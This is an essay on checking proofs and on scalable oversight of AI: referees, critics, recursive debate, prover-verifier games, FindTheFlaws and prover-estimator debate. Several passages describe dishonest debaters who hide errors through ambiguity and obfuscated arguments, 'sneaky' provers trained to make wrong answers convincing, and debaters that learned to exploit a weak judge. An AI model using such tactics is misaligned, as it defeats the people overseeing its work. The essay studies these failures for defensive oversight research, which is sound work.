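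*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) lists Yuen's first reactions on 2 August, beginning with "Wow". Yuen had spent a couple of years of graduate school on the problem.

One step of the proof, called greedy conditioning, is simple enough to follow in full. Suppose the players win all n rounds with probability ϑ, and let δ be a number between 0 and 1 such that ln(1/ϑ)/δ is less than n. The lemma states that there is a set D of at most ln(1/ϑ)/δ rounds such that, conditional on winning every round in D, the players win a randomly chosen remaining round with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if ϑ is 1/1000 and δ is 0.1, D needs at most 69 rounds.

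The set can be built one round at a time:

1. Start with D empty.
2. If the players' average chance of winning a remaining round, given that they win all of D, is at least 1 − δ, stop.
3. Otherwise, some remaining round has a chance below 1 − δ. Add it to D and return to step 2.

Each addition multiplies the probability of winning all of D by less than 1 − δ. After t additions, that probability is below (1 − δ)ᵗ, which is at most e^(−δt). But it can never fall below ϑ, because winning all n rounds includes winning those in D. So t is less than ln(1/ϑ)/δ, and the procedure stops in time.

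In August a published note corrected a reversed condition in this greedy step. The argument would fail with the condition reversed. If the rule added rounds that the players were *likely* to win, the probability of winning all of D might hardly fall, and nothing would limit the size of D.

Anyone who knows the technique can see which way the condition should go, and reversing it restores the proof. This also makes the error easy to miss, because a specialist, or a model that has seen many similar arguments, may read the intended condition instead of the printed one. That is another silent repair, though a fairly harmless one here because the lemma is true.

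Other researchers were already building on the result. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three*, posted on 12 August, uses the greedy lemma and two others from OpenAI's report as its black boxes. With ℓ standing for the logarithm of the number of possible answer pairs, OpenAI had bounded the players' chance by

exp(−c ε¹³ n / (ε + ℓ)),

where c is a positive constant. The new paper replaces ε¹³ with ε³, which is a much stronger bound when ε is small. The reversed condition did no damage to it, because it borrows only the statement of the lemma and the statement is correct. It would fail if either of the two harder lemmas turned out to be false. By October, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* listed both the OpenAI report and the August paper among its references.

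The two OpenAI errors look equally small on the page, but their effect on later papers depended on whether the results those papers used still held after the correction. A useful report on a flawed proof should therefore identify both the wrong line and the statements that are still safe to cite.

### What human referees catch and miss

Human refereeing is the obvious standard of comparison, and it can be very good. A 2026 paper in theoretical computer science was withdrawn after an anonymous referee found a gap in Lemma 4.1, on which all its results relied. *Retraction Note* (2026) explains that a bound on a certain probability held overall, but the argument needed it to hold given everything that had happened up to that point.

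A bound on a probability can hold overall but fail once more is known. If someone hides a prize at random in one of two boxes, the chance that it is in the left box is 1/2. After a glimpse inside that box, the chance is either 0 or 1, so a bound of 1/2 can fail. The paper used a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given its whole history, is never more than its present value. An overall bound is not enough to establish that. The lemma's formula may look correct on its own, so the referee had to notice how the proof used it later.

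Referees also miss many errors. Xi and colleagues point to controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process. All were minor and correctable, so this example doesn't show referees missing fatal flaws. These papers had also had many readers over the years, unlike most papers.

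Some arguments are too long to check in the usual way. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. It was not formally verified until November 2026.

Time is the scarcest resource in checking new results, because a model can produce proofs far faster than people can referee them in the traditional way. Reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. First Proof got its answers graded in two days, but only by paying experts and bringing them together. Leech and colleagues estimate that a result in OpenAI's release took about three hours of computation on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

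No published test seems to have given the same new papers to human referees and current models under equal conditions, so it is unclear which catches more errors. But a model can read a paper and raise specific objections within minutes, and a person can often settle each one quickly. Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals offer this check at submission and have referees examine any concrete objections. This could remove many mistakes before a referee spends weeks on the manuscript. If the model raises no objections, the referee still has to check the whole proof.

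## Using models to oversee technical work that people cannot check

A mathematician can often settle a model's objection to a published lemma in a few minutes, but sometimes the people responsible for the work can't judge the objection. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how people can use models to help them supervise work that is too hard or too plentiful to check alone. Most of its methods assume that checking an argument is easier than producing it, so a weaker overseer can still supervise a stronger author.

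### Is checking easier than proving?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this premise on programming problems and abstract puzzles whose answers can be checked by a program. Five models solved 60% to 74% of the problems themselves, but judged proposed answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. A yes-or-no verdict is easier to guess than an answer, but a model that accepted all its own answers would be right only about 60% to 74% of the time, so guessing does not explain the whole advantage.

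The evidence is less encouraging for proofs. When Kong and colleagues tested eleven models on 31 examination problems, better provers caught more flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.784) but tended to accept fewer valid ones. These tendencies nearly cancelled out, so proving ability had a correlation of only 0.214 with Balanced F1, the overall checking score. GPT-5.5-xhigh proved 62% of the problems and scored 58.0 as a checker, while GLM-5.2 proved 36% and had the best checking score, 68.1. If Balanced F1 is replaced with the plain average of the rates of catching flawed proofs and accepting valid ones, the correlation is about −0.16.

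The correlations are imprecise because they rest on only eleven entries. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.784 runs from about 0.35 to 0.94, so better provers probably catch more flawed proofs, but the link could be modest. The interval for the correlation of 0.214 runs from about −0.44 to 0.72, which is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The entries also aren't independent, because two are the same model at different reasoning settings. The published rates imply that the test contained only 45 flawed proofs. An automatic checker scored the models' own attempts.

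The strongest prover, GPT-5.5-xhigh, had difficulty checking proofs on these problems. Its balanced accuracy was about 58% when its reasons were graded as well as its verdicts, while a coin toss would get 50% on verdicts alone. These proofs were deliberately hard to judge, but a weak overseer would face such proofs more often when checking a strong author's work, since a strong author makes fewer obvious mistakes.

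### Adding a critic

One way to help a weak overseer is to give them a critic:

1. A model writes a solution.
2. A second model, or another copy of the first, looks for faults and explains each one.
3. A person, or a weaker model standing in for one, checks the objections and decides whether to accept the solution.

When a model points out an error, the overseer only has to recognise it, not find it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an early experiment from 2022, people who saw a model's critiques of text summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. That task was much simpler than refereeing a proof.

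Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic helps when the overseer is a weaker model. Their baseline was *consultancy*, in which the author of an answer argues for it unopposed. They then added a critic, which could agree or disagree with the author. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments. The table shows the change in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. For a reviewed sample of correct verdicts, it also shows how often the judge did its own checking.

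| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked for itself, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
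| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(The two figures for the first pair come from two versions of the judge's prompt. The changes in the last two rows are not statistically significant.)

In the first three pairs, the critic reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting correct ones stayed about the same. The judges could be much weaker than the authors. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles alone, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

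The critic made no difference in the last two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked less once they had a critic, and summarised its objections instead. Either factor could explain why the critic didn't help, but they occurred together, so their effects can't be separated. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. But someone could measure both factors before relying on a critic.

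Checking an objection to a proof can itself require mathematical expertise. If the objection is that a spectral sequence doesn't degenerate, a non-specialist may be no more able to judge it than the proof.

### Debating one step at a time

Debate is meant to reduce such objections to something the overseer can judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. In its recursive form, it works like this:

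1. One model, usually called Alice, makes a claim and supports it with several subclaims.
2. Her opponent, Bob, picks a subclaim that he thinks is false.
3. Alice supports that subclaim with smaller ones, and Bob picks again.
4. When the dispute is simple enough, a person decides who is right about that one point, and the winner of the point wins the debate.

In a debate over the earlier passage that wrongly applied dominated convergence to fₙ(x) = n x (1 − x²)ⁿ, Bob challenges the claim that an integrable function lies above the whole sequence. Alice offers g(x) = 1/√x. Bob replies that g is smaller than f₁₀₀ at x = 0.0705. The judge only has to calculate that f₁₀₀ is about 4.28 there and g is about 3.77. This ends Alice's defence, even though the judge has never read the rest of the passage.

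This works because Alice committed herself to a particular bound and Bob found a point where it fails. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports that, in experiments with people, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy was *cross-examination*, in which a copy of the debater is saved at the time of each statement and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

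Cross-examination suits the incoherent argument about primes, which used "dense" in two senses. One copy of Alice would have to define the word as she uses it when proving positive density, and another copy would have to define it as she uses it when citing Baire's theorem. Their definitions will differ if both answer truthfully, and if they agree on one definition instead, one of the two steps fails.

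Barnes and Christiano also dealt with arguments whose claims are all true but don't support the conclusion. In every round, the debaters can also dispute which answer is better given the claims. Without this rule, the opponent could challenge individual claims but not the connection between them. Barnes and Christiano give no figures for how often either rule works, and neither seems to have been tested on mathematical proofs.

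Experiments with debate in 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues note that the clearest gains came from reading-comprehension tests in which the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything. Proof checking is more like these tasks, since the judge can see the whole proof.

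Further argument after the first objection may also add little. When Elasky and colleagues removed all the rebuttals, leaving one statement from the critic, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This result applies only to judging answers, and the later rounds might still be useful for training.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test with people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, in which a single model argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

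The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group, of whom 38 were right before the debates and 53 afterwards. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic, which left room for correction. The debates helped people abandon false beliefs but didn't make them reliable judges, since 53 right answers out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing between two options.

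The results for models were also mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also summarise two 2026 experiments that used debate for training. In one, training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The other reportedly produced less exploitation than a standard method of training on model feedback. Debate may therefore reduce the danger of optimising against an imperfect checker, but it doesn't remove it.

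### Training for checkable writing

*Prover-verifier games* aim to train a model to write solutions that are easier to read, instead of helping the overseer read difficult ones. In a 2024 version by Kirchner and colleagues, a "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince a small verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earns them for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. As it improves, the helpful prover should learn to write solutions that a weak reader can check.

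The cost was accuracy. On school mathematics, the resulting model got about 60% of answers right, compared with 80% for one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid it by separating solving from explaining:

1. They train a solver only to get right answers, then leave it unchanged.
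2. A translator rewrites each solution. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.
3. A small verifier trains to distinguish solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones.
4. The translator trains against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats.

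The solver was right on 57.0% of the test problems and the faithful translator on 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. A single prover, trained in a similar way to Kirchner and colleagues' prover, reached 22.3%. But Kim and Lee point out that their single prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its low score. The models were small and old, with Llama 2 as the translator, and the problems were at school level. The translated solutions were generally shorter and more structured than the originals, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check.

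Kim and Lee also prove that the game's equilibria are exactly those in which the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects all incorrect ones, whoever produces them. Their proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, so that training can reach zero error. This is a strong assumption for oversight, where the original problem is that the verifier is weak.

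This game is also harder to apply to proofs because a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even when the argument is invalid. The verifier therefore learns to accept such solutions. Training a model to write checkable proofs would require labels for the reasoning itself, so experts would again be needed.

### Testing whether the overseer found the flaw

All three arrangements could improve verdicts without improving the reasons for them. Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws, published in March 2025, to let researchers detect such cases. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar. Each contains long solutions or arguments with expert judgments of whether they are sound or where they fail.

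One part contains 191 graduate-level science questions. For each question, a model drafted a solution that argued for a wrong answer, and one of 20 experts reviewed it. Seventeen of the experts had doctorates in relevant fields. Recchia and colleagues asked them for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and internet access, and the experts changed most of the drafts. The mathematics part has 95 questions with worked solutions, each paired with a corrupted version.

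Researchers can use the experts' labels to test an oversight method. A weak judge checks a stronger model's work, and neither can see the labels. The researchers can then count how often the method leads the judge to the real flaw, as well as to the right verdict.

Recchia and colleagues tested only unaided models, and found that skill at giving correct verdicts did not always go with skill at identifying errors. On the science questions, GPT-4o gave about as many correct verdicts as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, but was much worse at identifying the error. These models are now old, and even in 2025 the best models matched or exceeded the researchers' conservative human baselines on most of the datasets, with Lojban the clear exception.

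The programming results bear more directly on flawed proofs of true theorems. Recchia and colleagues collected explanations of whether a program worked. Some reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, and human experts identified the recorded fault in only 26% of these, compared with 60% of explanations that reached the wrong conclusion. The researchers suspect that errors are easier to find when the conclusion is wrong, although some of the low agreement may come from ambiguous cases.

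All but four of the corrupted mathematics solutions in FindTheFlaws reach wrong answers, so an overseer who can work out the answer independently knows that those solutions contain a mistake. The dataset is therefore a good test of whether an overseer can explain a failure, but its mathematics problems provide little evidence about how overseers handle flawed proofs of true theorems.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

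A critic or debater must find an error before it can point it out. Barnes and Christiano (2020) showed in experiments that a dishonest debater can often prevent an opponent from finding the error. In what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can say which step is at fault.

The dishonest debater starts with an answer to defend and chooses a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim holds and that it implies the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024. The argument therefore almost certainly rests on some false subclaims, but the debater does not know which. Barnes and Christiano's team could construct arguments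 like this for all the physics questions they were studying.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. A fast test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but always knowing which one would let an opponent factor the number, which is far beyond known methods. The opponent faces the same problem if the debater splits the range again. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about arguments that look like ordinary honest reasoning.

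This is hard to fix because small chances of error add up over a long proof. If a proof has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance that the whole proof is sound is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A critic can correctly say that the proof is probably flawed, but its best objection to any particular step is that the step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

Spot checks don't help much either. If a perfect reviewer checks 100 of the steps and finds them all sound, the chance that the whole proof is sound rises only from 37% to 41%. To reach 90%, the reviewer would have to check about 895 steps. An honest author of a correct 1,000-step proof is in the same position, because the judge still sees a long argument, no identified error, and an opponent who says the proof probably contains one.

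A counterexample to the theorem would let an honest debater win without finding the bad step. A second, independent proof would help an honest author. If each proof had an independent 37% chance of being sound, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one was. But neither method would help an overseer find out whether a single long proof of a true theorem works.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

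Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different task for the opponent. Bob no longer has to find the error. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true:

1. Alice answers a question, and Bob gives a probability for the claim in dispute.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
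3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction of the change and loses points for getting it wrong.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimate.

Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, while saying that one of the ten must be false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying that 90% is too high also gains her nothing on average. Because Bob's uncertainty is accurate, Alice's obfuscation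 no longer helps her.

But Bob can also give the same answer dishonestly when Alice is honest. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice knows they are all true, but she can show that he is off by only 10 percentage points on any subclaim, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion. With 1,000 subclaims, each of his estimates would be off by only 0.1 percentage points.

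Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. A small ρ means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to change sides to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof that needs all 1,000 of its steps, changing one step chosen at random overturns the proof, but each step has only a 1/1,000 chance of being changed, so ρ is 1,000.

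Splitting the proof into halves, then quarters, and so on doesn't avoid this. Both halves must hold, so ρ is 2 at each level, and a 1,000-step proof needs about ten levels. The protocol's difficulty grows with ρ raised to the power of the number of levels, here 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The guarantee also requires that Alice can answer every subclaim in her own argument correctly, and that training reaches a suitable equilibrium, in which neither debater can do noticeably better. Even then, Alice is only guaranteed to answer most questions correctly on average, so any particular answer may be wrong. Bob also needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, 2³ᵠ is about a billion.

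Alice loses on average when her argument isn't stable, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, because the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. They give mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that may depend precisely on every subclaim, and suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest.

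A subtle error in the definition of stability made the main theorem wrong in an earlier version of the paper. The definition bounded changes in conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected one bounds changes in each subclaim's overall probability. Three of the six authors found and fixed the mistake, and the current version dates from July 2026.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the protocol in October. Alice now says which of her subclaims are true. Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. In the drug example, if Alice is lying about the majority, a randomly picked supporting study has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie.

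With d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1 in 1,024, so Bob would need about 3,070 debates to have a 95% chance of catching the false claim. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, judgments. Unlike the earlier result, this one applies to every question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

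Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. A proof that needs all 1,000 of its steps would therefore require on the order of 1,000 judgments, about as many as reading the whole proof. This result concerns the worst case, in which an error could be anywhere and there are no clues to its location. Real errors often leave clues, and a skilled opponent may know where to look, but the protocol can't guarantee that the opponent will find them.

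### When author and reviewer think alike

Debate does not protect against an error that both debaters miss. If Alice makes a false claim and Bob sees nothing to challenge, nobody points the claim out to the person who might have noticed the error. As described earlier, a model that reads the same argument repeatedly misses many of the same errors each time, and different models' mistakes also overlap.

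In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the author and the critic were copies of the same model, and the judge came from the same developer. The critics still helped in three of the five pairs, so a model can find some of the mistakes made by a copy of itself. When critics were wrong, they mostly accepted bad answers instead of inventing objections. A judge that relies on such a critic will miss the same mistakes. No pair used a critic from another developer, so the experiments don't show how much a different model would help.

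Carro and colleagues found a related problem in groups of model judges. In panels of copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. This happened even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Discussion among copies may therefore lead a judge to drop a correct objection, so users of such panels should record each judge's objections before the discussion begins.

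Carro and colleagues found that adding more model judges did not significantly improve accuracy under any of the rules they tried for combining the judges' answers. For human judges, a vote weighted by confidence did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. The questions covered general science, though, and non-specialists might all accept the same bad step in a proof.

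### Arguments with premises that are not mathematics

Checking inferences in Lean avoids shared blind spots, but people will also have to judge arguments that no formal language fully captures. One example is a *safety case*, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. Researchers including Irving sketched a safety case in 2025 in which debate training produces honest systems. According to Elasky and colleagues, it depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward, and on assumptions about how training converges, what the model explores during training, and obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the sketch still has many gaps.

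Lean could check the theorem that prover-estimator debate leads to mostly correct answers if arguments are stable, subclaims are answerable and training reaches the right equilibrium. But Lean could not establish whether a particular company's training run reached that equilibrium. That is an empirical question, and adding the equilibrium as a hypothesis in Lean would only record the assumption.

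A safety case can also be incoherent in the same way as the argument about primes. In the theorem, honesty means answering yes-or-no questions correctly in a debate. A safety case might cite the theorem to conclude that the system is "honest" in the sense that it won't conceal its plans from its operators. Every step could look reasonable and the formal part could be valid, but the theorem wouldn't support the conclusion without a further argument connecting the two meanings. Cross-examination is at least designed to expose this kind of shift.

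Debate may suit some parts of a safety case better than a proof, because several independent experiments can support an empirical premise, so one faulty experiment need not overturn it. But the whole case may still need every premise to hold. People also have to judge the evidence at the end of each debate, and if they all make the same mistake, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic human errors among the problems their protocol does not solve.
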